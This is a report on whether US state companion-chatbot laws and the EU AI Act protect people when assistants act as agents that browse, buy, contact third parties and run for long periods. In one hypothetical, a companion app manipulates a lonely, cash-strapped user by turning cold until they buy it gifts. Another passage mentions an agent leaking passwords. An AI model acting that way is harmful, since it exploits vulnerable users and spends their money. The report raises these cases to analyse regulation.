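# Whether consumer chatbot protections still apply once assistants become autonomous agents

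## What chatbot laws protect and what agents do differently

A chatbot is an AI system whose main function is to converse with people by text or voice. Examples include general assistants such as ChatGPT, the help window on a bank's website, and apps that offer an artificial friend or partner. Lawmakers have worried most about this last kind, the companion chatbot, which can keep up a social or emotional relationship with its user, though each state words its definition differently. Since 2025, US states have passed several laws to protect people who talk to such systems, and since 2 August 2026 the European Union has required companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI.

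An AI agent often runs on the same underlying model as a chatbot, but it uses tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment card to carry out a task over several steps with limited human direction. Some apps now do both, so a person who opens one to chat about restaurants can end up having it book a table. Legislators wrote their rules with chat in mind, and it is much less clear how far those rules protect people once the software starts booking, buying and writing to others.

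### From replying to acting

The language model inside a chatbot takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it cannot open a web page or spend money. In a chat, the model replies to the user's message, and nothing more happens until the user writes again.

To make an agent, developers wrap the model in a program that offers it a list of tools. The user states a goal. The model produces a plan or just a first step, then a tool call, which is a short formatted request to do something such as search for a product or open a page. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, such as the text of the page, an error message or a booking confirmation. The model then uses that result to produce the next step. One sentence from the user can start a cycle of hundreds of steps, which ends when the task is finished, the program hits a limit that its developer set, or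 the agent stops to ask the user something.

British regulators use this cycle to distinguish agents from assistants. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators work together, calls it a "plan–act loop" in *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). The DRCF does not count an assistant that only looks something up online as an agent, because it does nothing further with what it finds. The Competition and Markets Authority, one of the four, similarly says in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that today's chatbots mainly generate responses, while agents also decide what to do next and do it. The difference is one of degree, and many products fall in between.

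Four abilities of agents matter for the law. An agent can browse, reading pages and filling in forms that its user never sees. It can also buy things. The DRCF points out that an agent may compare offers, accept a seller's terms and pay almost at the same moment, too fast for the user to follow, and *Agentic AI and consumers* adds the risk that it steers people towards products that earn somebody more money but suit the buyer less well. An agent can contact third parties, people who did not instruct it, such as a shop clerk or the recipient of an email. Finally, it can run for hours or weeks on a single instruction, so its mistakes can pile up unnoticed. The DRCF gives the example of an agent that manages an inbox and passes on passwords or confidential emails.

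Surveys disagree widely on how many consumers use such agents. *40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults in which 8% used agentic AI, though 40% would hand over at least one everyday task. Booking a restaurant was the most popular, at 12%. *US consumers embrace AI agents but fear money risk* (Bacudo, 2026) reports a survey by the fraud-prevention company SEON in which 68% of 2,026 adults used an AI agent every week, and half disliked the idea of an agent using their card even for a purchase they had asked for.

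SEON's 68% is hard to accept as a measure of agent use in the sense used here. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026, and only 49% used chatbots at all, according to The Next Web (2026). Many of SEON's respondents probably had an ordinary chatbot in mind. The 8% looks more accurate for mid-2026, but it too comes from a company with a commercial interest, a public relations firm that helps brands appear in AI answers. Rijo notes that the firm did not disclose how it had explained the word "agent" to respondents.

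It is easier to establish what agents can do for consumers. Google's AI Mode began taking restaurant reservations in the United States in November 2025 and in the United Kingdom in April 2026. In August 2026 ChatGPT gained table booking through Yelp, and Google Maps gained food ordering.

### How the laws came about

California's bot law, which took effect on 1 July 2019, was the first such regulation in the country, according to *I Am Robot* by the law firm Perkins Coie. *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, as published by Public.Law, bars anyone from using a bot online to trick a person in California into a purchase or a vote while hiding that it is a bot. Anyone who discloses the bot is not liable. Few people confided in bots at the time, and Steptoe, another law firm, traces the bill partly to fears of election interference by fake Twitter accounts.

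The cases that moved legislators involved young users. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026), a survey of the field by a US think tank, counted 13 lawsuits by March 2026, most of them from parents whose children had harmed themselves, or tried to, after talking with a chatbot. The best known, Garcia v. Character Technologies, concerned a 14-year-old boy in Florida who died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Across these suits, parents and state lawyers allege that companies made their chatbots so human-like that users became emotionally dependent on them, and that safety features such as age checks worked badly or did not exist.

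New York acted first, with a law on what it calls AI companions that took effect on 5 November 2025. Mitrani's *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* puts the maximum penalty at $15,000 a day. California's governor signed the Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), or SB 243, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It lets injured people sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

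Emotional dependence was among the reasons for SB 243. A California Legislature analysis of an earlier draft describes a ban on reward systems that foster addictive engagement and a requirement for regular outside audits, but the enacted text has neither. It addresses the concern mostly by requiring that known minors be reminded to take a break at least every three hours. Other states have since gone further. Washington's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, restricts what it calls manipulative engagement techniques towards minors, and Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, gives building romantic bonds as an example.

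State lawmaking on chatbots sped up in 2026. In March the Future of Privacy Forum was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states, 53% of them from Democrats and 46% from Republicans. By 1 September twelve states had enacted companion chatbot laws, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in effect. The other nine (Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington) take effect in 2027, so most of these laws are still untested in practice.

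Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence from 2024, includes a duty to make sure people know they are interacting with AI. The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), better known as the Article 50 guidelines, give the aims as reducing impersonation, deception, fraud and manipulation at scale, which are close to the concerns behind California's 2019 law. These aims do not include preventing suicide or emotional dependence, and Article 50 does not require any help for users in crisis.

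### What the laws require

Tobey and colleagues, lawyers at DLA Piper, sort the contents of the twelve state laws into four groups. All twelve laws require disclosure, meaning that the operator (the company that makes the chatbot available to users) must tell people they are dealing with an AI. Some states require only a notice at the start, while others require reminders during long conversations. Washington also requires operators to stop the chatbot from claiming to any user that it is human.

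All twelve laws also require a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting suicidal or self-harm statements and referring the person to help such as a hotline. In most states, operators cannot offer a chatbot without one. A few states also require the protocol to cover other dangers, including eating disorders and violence towards others. If a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral, Oregon requires the operator to have a further intervention ready that draws on clinical practice.

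All the state chatbot laws except New York's and Rhode Island's include safeguards for minors. Operators must take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep children talking, and prevent the chatbot from discouraging children who want to ask an adult for help. Parents often get control over privacy settings and screen time. Most of these duties apply only when the operator knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor, though Colorado and Georgia require operators to estimate age. Connecticut goes further and prohibits companies from offering minors a companion chatbot if they could foresee that it is capable of certain harmful interactions.

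Several states also bar chatbots from posing as professionals, usually therapists, out of concern that users will trust an AI too readily if it appears to give expert advice. Colorado extends the rule to other licensed professions, including dietitians and attorneys. At least eight other state laws cover only chatbots that offer, or seem to offer, mental health care.

These duties fit a situation in which the person who may come to harm is present and talking to the chatbot. In the section that the New York State Senate (2025) publishes as *Prohibitions and requirements*, the crisis duty concerns suicidal thoughts "expressed by a user to the AI companion". California's hotline referral also depends on what the user expresses. The three-hour reminders in both states continue for as long as the interaction does, and New York requires them for users of any age, according to Public.Law's *N.Y.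 General Business Law Section 1702* (2025). The safeguards for minors depend on the user's age, not the age of anyone else the system might contact.

Legislators had good reason to picture a person talking to a chatbot, because that is what the children in the lawsuits had been doing. Two of the laws also cover people other than the user. California's 2019 law protects anyone the bot communicates with, and the Article 50 guidelines expressly cover agents that deal with other people while they make bookings, handle correspondence or complete purchases. But both concern disclosure, and the 2019 law applies only to deception over sales and votes. The crisis protocols, the protections for minors and the ban on posing as a professional nearly always cover only the person in the conversation.

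### Four example agents

This report tests each protection against four invented agents with realistic abilities. The Article 50 guidelines list correspondence, negotiation and purchases among agents' tasks, and the DRCF discusses inbox management and payments.

The *companion* is a companion app on a phone. Its user, who might be sixteen or sixty, talks to it most evenings and has come to rely on it. The app stores earlier conversations and refers back to them. Its operator has added two tools that let it message the user's contacts and order gifts with a saved card. Of the four, it is closest to what legislators had in mind, and there is little doubt that the companion laws apply to the evening conversations. It is less clear whether they apply when the app messages the user's sister or spends the user's money.

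The *shopper* is a general assistant of the kind many people use for recipes and homework. Its user tells it to buy a laptop for under $900 by Friday, gives it access to a card and closes the window. The shopper reads reviews, compares shops, accepts one shop's terms and pays. The user learns from the receipt which laptop it bought. This is a delegated purchase, which an agent makes for a user who does not confirm the final order. The user and the assistant may exchange only twenty words, none of them about anything personal.

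The *correspondent* emails strangers for its user and phones them with a synthetic voice. It asks landlords about flats, haggles with a garage over a repair and chases an overdue refund. The receptionist who answers has opened no app and agreed to no terms of service, and may not realise that a machine is calling. This is a real conversation between a person and a machine, but most of the state laws are written to protect the chatbot's user, not the people it contacts.

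The user of an *inbox manager* connects an email account, writes one standing instruction to keep the inbox under control, and may not write to the agent again for weeks. In the meantime, the agent sorts the mail, answers routine messages, makes appointments and renews subscriptions. It processes everything that arrives, from newsletters to a friend's long letter about a bad month. The inbox contains a great deal of conversation, but almost none of it is between the user and the agent.

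| Agent | Browses | Buys | Contacts third parties | Runs for long periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | No | Gifts, with a saved card | The user's contacts, by message | Months, but mostly in conversation |
| Shopper | Yes | One laptop, without final confirmation | Rarely, perhaps a shop's staff | Minutes to days |
| Correspondent | To find people and numbers | No, though it may agree terms | Strangers, by email and phone | Hours to days |
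| Inbox manager | Only to follow up on mail | Renewals of subscriptions | Anyone who writes to the user | Weeks, without a prompt |

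## Which agents count as a chatbot under US state laws

A state chatbot law protects an agent's user only if the agent fits the law's definition of a chatbot, and legislators have not settled on a single definition. Gluck and Fryc (2026) sorted the state and federal proposals of February 2026 into eleven types in their chart *Chatbot Definitional Approaches*. Five define chatbots in general, three define companion chatbots, and three concern mental health care. The Future of Privacy Forum, which published the chart, notes that small changes in wording can bring whole classes of product under a law or leave them out.

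The definitions relevant to the four example agents depend on conversation, the ability to sustain a relationship, certain behaviours, or the developer's intent.

### Software that simulates conversation

The Nebraska Legislature's *Legislative Bill 525* (2026), which the governor approved on 14 April 2026, regulates the "conversational artificial intelligence service", meaning software that is "accessible to the general public" and "primarily simulates human conversation and interaction" through text, images or sound. Colorado's act uses nearly the same words. According to the official summary of the signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Operator Requirements* (2026), the communications must also be "adaptive", which probably excludes menus with fixed answers. Idaho's law closely follows Nebraska's, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot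 Laws* (2026), and Tobey and colleagues put Iowa's in the same group.

Whether an agent counts as a chatbot depends largely on the word "primarily". Gluck and Fryc list bills from Vermont, Arizona and Massachusetts that would have covered any automated system that simulates conversation, which could include an old customer-service program working from a script. Nebraska's wording excludes software that converses a little but mostly does something else. This is easy to apply to a chat app but hard to apply to an agent, because the Nebraska act gives no way of measuring what a program primarily does. A shopping agent may exchange twenty words with its user and then read three hundred pages of reviews. It would be primarily conversational if judged by what the user sees, but not if judged by what the program does.

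The wording also does not specify who is on the other side of the conversation. It fits quite well with software that talks to strangers on the phone while its user is at work, though the drafters probably did not have such software in mind.

The phrase "accessible to the general public" is easier to apply. Draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) extend it to any product that consumers can get directly, whether free, sold by subscription or behind a paywall, but not to systems that a company keeps for its own staff. All four example agents are consumer products, so they meet this part of the test.

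### Software that can sustain a relationship

California defines companion chatbots by what they can do. Under the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), better known as SB 243, a companion chatbot has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is capable of meeting a user's social needs". The act lists human-like features and "being able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" as signs of that capability. This part of the definition does not mention the product's purpose, so the law firm ZwillGen (2025) expected the act to apply to many general-purpose language models.

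The act does not define "social needs" or "relationship", and a court could read either term broadly or narrowly. Still, a general assistant that remembers its user's divorce and responds kindly when it comes up would seem to qualify under most readings. The same assistant may now also book restaurant tables and buy laptops for the user.

Connecticut belongs with California, although Tobey and colleagues group it with Nebraska and Colorado. Under the signed text of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), an "artificial intelligence companion" has a natural language interface, gives adaptive, human-like responses and "is able to sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". The definition does not mention simulating conversation. It also leaves out California's wording about social needs, so it is wider than California's on that point.

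Lawyers disagree about how broad Connecticut's definition is. DLA Piper (2026), writing three weeks before the governor signed the act, thought it appeared to cover every general-purpose chatbot available to consumers. The firm found the definition much narrower in AB 1064, a California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed on the ground that it might in effect ban children from using conversational bots. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* describes Connecticut's definition as more targeted than those of Nebraska and Idaho. Connecticut's wording is narrower because, unlike theirs, it requires a lasting relationship. But any assistant with a memory and a friendly manner can arguably sustain one, so DLA Piper's reading looks closer to how the definition will work for general assistants. Connecticut does exclude many dedicated task tools.

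### Software that behaves like a companion

New York has the most detailed definition. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate "a sustained human or human-like relationship with a user", whether romantic or platonic. The system must do all of the following: retain information from earlier sessions and about the user's preferences to personalise the exchange and keep it going, ask "unprompted or unsolicited emotion-based questions" that go beyond answering the user, and sustain an ongoing dialogue about matters personal to the user.

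New York's statute joins the three conditions with "and", so a system that meets only two is not an AI companion. Most useful agents do at least one of the three things. An inbox manager with no memory would be close to useless, and one that never contacted its user unprompted could not warn about a missed bill. Agents usually fall outside the definition because the unprompted questions must concern emotions. Bills in Virginia and Tennessee that follow New York's model drop that requirement, according to Gluck and Fryc. Under wording like that in the bills, an agent that asked unprompted whether to renew a magazine subscription might meet the condition on unprompted questions, and only the other two conditions would exclude it.

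Gluck and Fryc classify New York's definition as based on behaviour, but the statute begins with the word "designed". A company whose assistant starts asking about users' feelings could argue that it never designed the assistant to do so. The counterargument is that a company that notices this and does nothing has made a design choice, and the statute's text does not settle which argument is right.

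New York also counts someone as a user only if they use the AI companion "for personal use within the state", and Connecticut has the same limit. A landlord who answers a call from someone else's agent is not using that agent in any ordinary sense.

### Software that its developer means as a companion

Gluck and Fryc write that the GUARD Act (S. 3062), a US Senate bill, identifies companions by intent, meaning whether the developer designed or marketed the system to simulate interpersonal or emotional relationships. They also list it among the bills with a wider category of chatbot, which covers any system that accepts open-ended input and generates content not fixed in advance. Most of these bills exclude systems that can only reply on a narrow topic.

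A shopping agent built on a language model accepts open-ended instructions and writes its own text, so it would be a chatbot under the GUARD Act, though not a companion. A test based on intent is the easiest for a company to predict and plan around, because an assistant that the developer designs and sells as a helper stays outside the companion category however attached its users become.

### When each law starts to apply

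The nine laws not yet in force do not all start on the same day.

| State | What brings software under the law | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Design to simulate a relationship through three behaviours | 5 November 2025 |
| California | Ability to meet social needs | 1 January 2026 |
| Hawaii | Human-like features and a lasting relationship | Already in force |
| Colorado | Primarily simulating conversation | 1 January 2027 |
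| Connecticut | Ability to sustain a relationship | 1 January 2027 |
| Oregon and Washington | Human-like features and a lasting relationship | 1 January 2027 |
| Nebraska and Idaho | Primarily simulating conversation | 1 July 2027 |
| Iowa | Simulating conversation | 2027 |
| Georgia and Rhode Island | Human-like features and a lasting relationship | 2027 |

The entries for Hawaii, Oregon, Washington, Georgia and Rhode Island are based on what Tobey and colleagues say is true of most of the twelve laws, so individual statutes may be more specific. For example, Gluck and Fryc grouped the February version of Washington's bill, HB 2225, with New York's law, which lists three behaviours.

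Governor Lamont signed Connecticut's act on 27 May 2026, and its parts take effect at different times between October 2026 and January 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026). The three sections on AI companions take effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's record dates the signing of Colorado's law to 29 May 2026, while the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* dates it to 1 July. Both give 1 January 2027 as the date the law's duties begin.

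### What the exclusions take out

Tobey and colleagues found that all of the laws except Hawaii's have exceptions for business uses or other narrow functions. Some exceptions depend on how people use the software, and others on what the company designed and marketed it for. Some apply only if the exempt use is the software's sole use, while others apply if it is the main one. Four of the statutes compare as follows.

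| Exclusion | California | Connecticut | New York | Nebraska |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Sole use | Sole use, and no marketing as a companion | Sole use by a business | Sole use by a business |
| Business operations | Sole use | Sole use, and no marketing as a companion | Sole use inside a business | Sole use inside a business |
| Productivity and research | Sole use | Sole use, and no marketing as a companion | Primary design and marketing | Primary design and marketing, but only for businesses, developers or researchers |
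| Narrow topic or task | None | Task-specific tools, unless mainly about mental health | None | Design for a narrow topic |
| Game characters | Only if unable to leave the subject of the game | Only if unable to leave the subject of the game | None | None |
| Voice devices | Stand-alone speakers that form no relationship | Stand-alone speakers that form no relationship | None | Any voice assistant for a consumer device |

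California excludes a bot "used only for" customer service, business operations, productivity and analysis, internal research or technical assistance. A general assistant that people use for both spreadsheets and company has other uses, so it remains a companion chatbot. If the exclusion used "primarily" instead of "only", the operator would have a decent argument that the whole product was exempt.

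It is less clear whose use counts. If one user seeking companionship is enough to defeat the exclusion, no general assistant will qualify. If each user's habits decide, the same assistant is a companion chatbot for one customer and an office tool for the next, and the operator would have to monitor every user to know its duties. The phrase "a bot that is used only for" suggests that the test applies to the bot as a whole, as does the duty to publish a single crisis protocol for the platform. On that reading, California's exclusion is of almost no use to general assistants and mainly helps tools that can do only one kind of work.

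New York's definition of an AI companion excludes systems "primarily designed and marketed for providing efficiency improvements or, research or technical assistance". The exclusion depends on how the company designs and markets the system, regardless of how people use it. A productivity assistant is therefore not an AI companion even if a user confides in it every night, provided that the company really did build and sell it as a productivity assistant.

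None of Nebraska's exclusions fits a general consumer assistant. The closest covers software designed and marketed mainly for commercial use by businesses. Coverage therefore depends on whether the assistant "primarily simulates" conversation, as the definition requires. Most people would say that a chat window does, but this becomes a little less obvious with each tool the operator adds.

Products with mixed uses are hard to classify even when they have no tools. Before the governor signed SB 243, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that the bill might turn a hotel's virtual concierge into a legal liability if guests liked it so much that they kept talking to it and perhaps booked a longer stay. A concierge provides customer service, but once the hotel wants guests to linger, it is harder to argue that customer service is the concierge's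 only use. The Future of Privacy Forum sees the same problem across the bills, many of which leave unclear whether an exclusion applies when the listed use is only the system's main purpose. Agents usually have mixed uses, since people want an agent that can do many things.

Narrow-topic exclusions are more favorable to single-purpose agents. Connecticut excludes narrow tools built for a particular task, whose outputs concern "a discrete topic or function", as long as their main function is not to discuss mental health. Nebraska excludes software designed to give outputs on "a narrow and discrete topic". Connecticut's addition of "or function" could matter a lot, because an inbox manager handles mail on many topics, but managing mail is arguably one function.

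California and Connecticut exclude a game character only if it cannot discuss mental health, self-harm or sexual conduct, or keep up a conversation on anything outside the game. They exclude a voice device only if it is stand-alone, forms no lasting relationship with the user and is unlikely to stir the user's emotions. Nebraska excludes voice assistants without these conditions. Its act may therefore not cover a phone's built-in voice assistant that can buy things and answer mail, but may cover a separate chat app with the same abilities.

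Connecticut also excludes school tools, health care support and companies that supply a model to others without controlling how it reaches the public. Nebraska's exclusion for features inside another application could matter more for agents. It applies as long as that application is not itself a conversational service. This exclusion alone would exempt an inbox manager offered as a button in an ordinary email program.

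Colorado came closest to describing what an agent does. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 26-1263* (2026), as amended by the House in April 2026, excludes software "primarily designed to provide commerce-related or transactional assistance" and names shopping, ordering, payments, delivery and returns among the examples. That version exempts a narrow-topic tool or a voice assistant only if it cannot produce sexual content or keep up a dialogue about suicide. It sets no such condition for commerce tools, so a shopping agent that can talk about suicide could still be exempt.

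The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* then loosened the condition for voice assistants, which had to be unable to "encourage" such a dialogue rather than unable to "maintain" it. It also added an exclusion for features inside other software. The Senate made more changes on the floor on 8 May, so the signed act may differ from the April and committee wordings. In *Colorado's New Chatbot Law May Be Defined By Its Carveouts*, the lawyers Fox and Shah (2026) suggest that these exclusions may largely determine what the law covers.

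### The four agents under each definition

The table applies the definitions and exclusions together. Where it has "probably", the statute supports an argument on either side.

| Agent | Simulates conversation (Nebraska, Colorado) | Can sustain a relationship (California, Connecticut) | Three behaviours (New York) | Developer's intent (GUARD Act bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companion | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered as a companion |
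| Shopper, as part of a general assistant | Probably covered | Probably covered | Probably not covered | Chatbot, but not a companion |
| Correspondent | Probably covered in Nebraska, probably not in Colorado | Probably not covered | Not covered | Chatbot, but not a companion |
| Inbox manager | Probably not covered | Probably not covered, while users keep to mail | Not covered | Probably a chatbot, but not a companion |

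The companion app is fairly clearly covered in both California and New York. It talks with its user most evenings, remembers what they said and presumably asks how their day went, and its operator markets it as company. Its two tools do not change this. In California, the ability to buy gifts would help the operator only if the app did nothing but work the law excludes. In New York, the operator would have to redesign the app as an efficiency tool and market it that way.

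Whether the shopping agent is covered depends on the product it belongs to, because the definitions classify whole products rather than single tasks. Here, the user gave the order to a general assistant. That assistant probably counts as a companion chatbot in California because it can hold a warm conversation and remember it the next week, even though this user wanted only a laptop. It probably counts in Connecticut too, because it also helps with homework and recipes and so is hardly a narrow tool. New York's definition probably excludes it because the developer did not design it to ask unprompted questions about feelings.

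Connecticut would probably exclude a shopping agent sold as a separate app because it is a task-specific tool, and the April wording of Colorado's bill would exclude it by name. California's act does not list shopping among its excluded uses, so the operator would do better to argue that the app cannot meet anyone's social needs. The list does include "productivity and analysis related to source information", which might cover buying a laptop but sounds more like summarising documents. These laws could therefore require a crisis protocol for only one of two apps that buy the same laptop in the same way.

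There is a strong case that the correspondent is a conversational service in Nebraska, stronger than for the shopper, because it mostly phones strangers and talks like a person. It discusses flats, repairs and refunds, which is too wide a range for the narrow-topic exclusion. Colorado's commerce exclusion would probably exempt it if the April wording survived, since nearly all its calls concern a transaction. In California, the company could argue that the correspondent exchanges a few instructions with its user and has no relationship with anyone. SB 243 does not define "user", so a receptionist who has spoken to it six times might claim to be one, though that argument seems weak.

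Even when a law covers an agent, parts of it may not protect the receptionist. Nebraska's safeguards for minors protect account holders, and its crisis protocol responds to "user prompts". The receptionist is not an account holder and, on the natural reading, is not a user either.

The inbox manager shows how New York's definition and exclusions conflict. Suppose its developer updates it to remember months of correspondence and the user's preferences, which meets the condition on memory, and to send messages unprompted. A reminder about an unpaid bill would not count, because the definition requires unprompted questions to be emotional. But if the inbox manager notices the friend's letter about a bad month, asks the user how it made them feel, and keeps returning to the subject over the following weeks, it is asking unprompted emotional questions and sustaining a dialogue on personal matters.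 If the developer designed these features to simulate a human-like relationship, the inbox manager fits the definition of an AI companion.

The agent would still be exempt because the company built and sold it mainly to save people time. The exclusion for efficiency tools applies however the agent and its user interact, and it would stop applying only if companionship became a main part of the agent's design or advertising.

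California's act would give the opposite result if the developer changed nothing but users began to chat with the inbox manager late at night. Its language model could already respond warmly and remember, so it was arguably already capable of meeting social needs. It was excluded because people used it only for their mail. Once they also use it to chat, it loses the exclusion, possibly before anyone at the company notices.

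If Tobey and colleagues are right, Hawaii would have no exclusion for an agent to lose. Coverage would depend entirely on whether the agent shows human-like features and sustains a relationship, so even a plain customer-service agent could be covered if it did both. This reading is uncertain because Gluck and Fryc list two Hawaii bills from the same session that contained extensive exclusions.

### Do the exclusions spare tools or let companions escape?

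Legislators may have written the exclusions to leave task software alone. The lawsuits that led to these laws concerned children who had grown attached to companion characters, not scheduling tools. Colorado's list of shopping, payments and returns is also hard to explain in any other way. If legislators did mean to exclude task software, the shopper and the inbox manager fall outside most of the laws as intended.

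The other reading is that a company can exempt a companion chatbot from the law by giving it tasks to do. This risk varies by state. In California, adding tasks does not exempt a companion, because the exclusion applies only to bots with no use beyond the excluded ones. Connecticut's business and productivity exclusion also requires sole use, and it bars the company from marketing the bot to consumers as a companion. The state's separate exclusion for task-specific tools covers only narrow ones, which rules out a companion that talks about everything.

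New York and Nebraska leave operators more room to claim an exclusion. A New York operator could call its companion a "life organiser", add a calendar and an expenses page, and argue that its primary purpose was now efficiency. That argument would be weak if conversation remained the main attraction, since the exclusion depends on design as well as marketing, but it would get stronger as the product did more real work. A Nebraska operator could put the companion inside a larger application, such as a calendar or a photo album, and claim the exclusion for embedded features, which does not require the feature to be unemotional.

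Colorado's senators seem to have noticed this gap. Their committee's version of the embedded-feature exclusion covers only features "not designed to simulate emotional companionship", and it does not cover features of social media platforms. An assistant in a mail program is therefore exempt, but an AI girlfriend in a photo app is not. Connecticut's clause about marketing has a similar effect. If other states want to exempt task agents without also exempting companion chatbots, a condition like this works better than a longer list of exempt uses.

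Neither reading covers an agent that starts as a tool and becomes a confidant because its users want one. Its developer has not evaded the law, and its users may come to depend on it as much as people depend on companion chatbots. California's act can apply to such an agent, but New York's mostly cannot.

### Laws and rules that mention agents

The chatbot definitions in New York, California, Connecticut and Nebraska statutes do not mention AI agents. New York's and Connecticut's use the word "agent", but in its traditional legal sense of a person who acts for the operator. None of Gluck and Fryc's eleven types is for AI agents, and the Colorado Department of Law's draft rules do not define a term for them either.

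An agent clearly counts as artificial intelligence under both the California and New York acts. California's definition covers systems that vary in their "level of autonomy" and whose outputs can influence "physical or virtual environments", and New York's covers systems that make decisions as well as predictions. The acts exclude agents at the next step, where they limit their coverage to conversation or companionship.

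Connecticut's act addresses software that acts by itself in a section protecting employees who report dangers at AI companies. That section covers the risk that a model "engages in any conduct, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision" amounting to a cyberattack, or to what would be theft if a person did it. It concerns disasters with more than fifty people dead or injured, or over a billion dollars in losses. The act's part on AI companions contains nothing about what a companion might do with a user's saved payment card.

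Colorado may be the first state to give more detailed guidance. Rule 8 of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules* (2026) clarifies the exemptions from the definition of a conversational service. The Attorney General invited comments until 26 October 2026, and under the draft the rules take effect on 1 January 2027. Whether Colorado's law protects shoppers who use software that both chats and shops will depend on how the final rules treat that software. Tobey and colleagues think that regulators and courts elsewhere may borrow from the rules, because no other state with such a law has comparable guidance.

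Illinois regulates an activity and does not define a chatbot. Its 2025 law, HB 1806, applies to any AI system that provides therapy requiring a licensed professional. Nevada's AB 406 takes a similar approach to mental and behavioural health care. Both laws can apply whether the system waits for messages or works through an inbox on its own. An inbox manager that began to counsel the friend with the bad month could fall under the Illinois law, though probably not under any state's companion definition.

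## How the EU AI Act classifies agents

Like the Illinois law on AI therapy, the EU AI Act regulates AI mainly by use. It applies to any "AI system", and the duties it imposes depend mostly on the purpose for which a company offers the system. It has no separate category for chatbots or agents, so a shopping agent's classification doesn't depend on whether it "primarily" simulates conversation.

Article 3(1) defines an AI system much as California's SB 243 defines artificial intelligence, and both definitions refer to varying levels of autonomy. An agent that reads reviews, picks a laptop and pays for it fits the Article 3(1) definition at least as well as a chatbot does.

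In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, an answer on its help site for companies, the European Commission also concludes that the existing definitions cover agents. It reasons that an agent typically contains a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task, and that its interface usually makes the whole an AI system, so the rules for models and for systems both apply. The Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

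The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act in July 2026, but only in a technical annex. The annex lists codes for the independent bodies that assess some high-risk systems, and one code covers emerging technologies, including agentic AI. The code records what a body is competent to assess and creates no duty for anyone who makes or uses an agent.

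### The four tiers

The Act bans some practices, regulates high-risk systems closely, requires transparency from others and leaves the rest almost unregulated. The tiers can overlap. According to the European Commission's Article 50 guidelines, a system that meets its transparency duties may still be high-risk or even unlawful.

Article 5 contains the bans, most of which have applied since 2 February 2025. Two matter particularly for agents: the ban on subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerability because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. Both require that the system materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They apply even if the company did not intend the distortion.

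Suppose a companion app detects that its user is lonely and short of money, and responds coldly whenever the user stops buying it gifts. A chatbot could only urge the user to buy, but an agent with a saved card can place the order itself. Spending twenty euros this way would probably not count as significant harm, but draining a savings account probably would. The European Commission notes that companies may have to build safeguards into their agents to avoid such practices.

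The 2026 amendment added two bans, which have applied since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic intimate images or recordings of identifiable people made without their consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A company can break either ban unintentionally if its system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material and lacks reasonable safeguards. This would matter for a companion app whose operator adds an image generator.

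A system can be high-risk because it is a product that needs independent assessment, or a safety component of one, or because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must manage risks, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that the systems conform to the Act before selling them.

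The transparency tier consists of the systems that Article 50 covers. Most consumer agents belong in it because nearly all of them exchange messages with at least their own users.

According to the European Commission (2025), all other systems can go on the market with only one requirement, a mild duty on companies to support AI literacy among their staff. When preparing the Act, the Commission expected 85% of AI systems to fall into this category. That estimate predates consumer agents, few of which would qualify. An agent would qualify if, for example, it exchanged data only with other software and its output never reached a person.

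Even an agent in the lowest tier is still regulated. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal paper on compliance, providers of agents may also have duties under EU laws on data protection, cybersecurity, online platforms and product liability.

### High-risk uses that an agent might have

Credit and job selection are the parts of Annex III that a consumer agent is most likely to touch. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explains both. The Commission took comments until 23 July and is to adopt a final version afterwards. Neither version will bind a court.

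Software that assesses a person's creditworthiness or gives them a credit score is high-risk, unless its main purpose is to detect fraud. In the draft's chapter on Annex III, the European Commission excludes assistants that help someone complete a credit application, even if they predict how particular answers would affect the result. An agent that applies for a loan on its user's behalf is therefore probably not high-risk, but the lender's software that scores the application usually is. Similarly, software that scores would-be tenants' finances for a landlord can be high-risk, while an agent that helps a tenant search for a flat is not.

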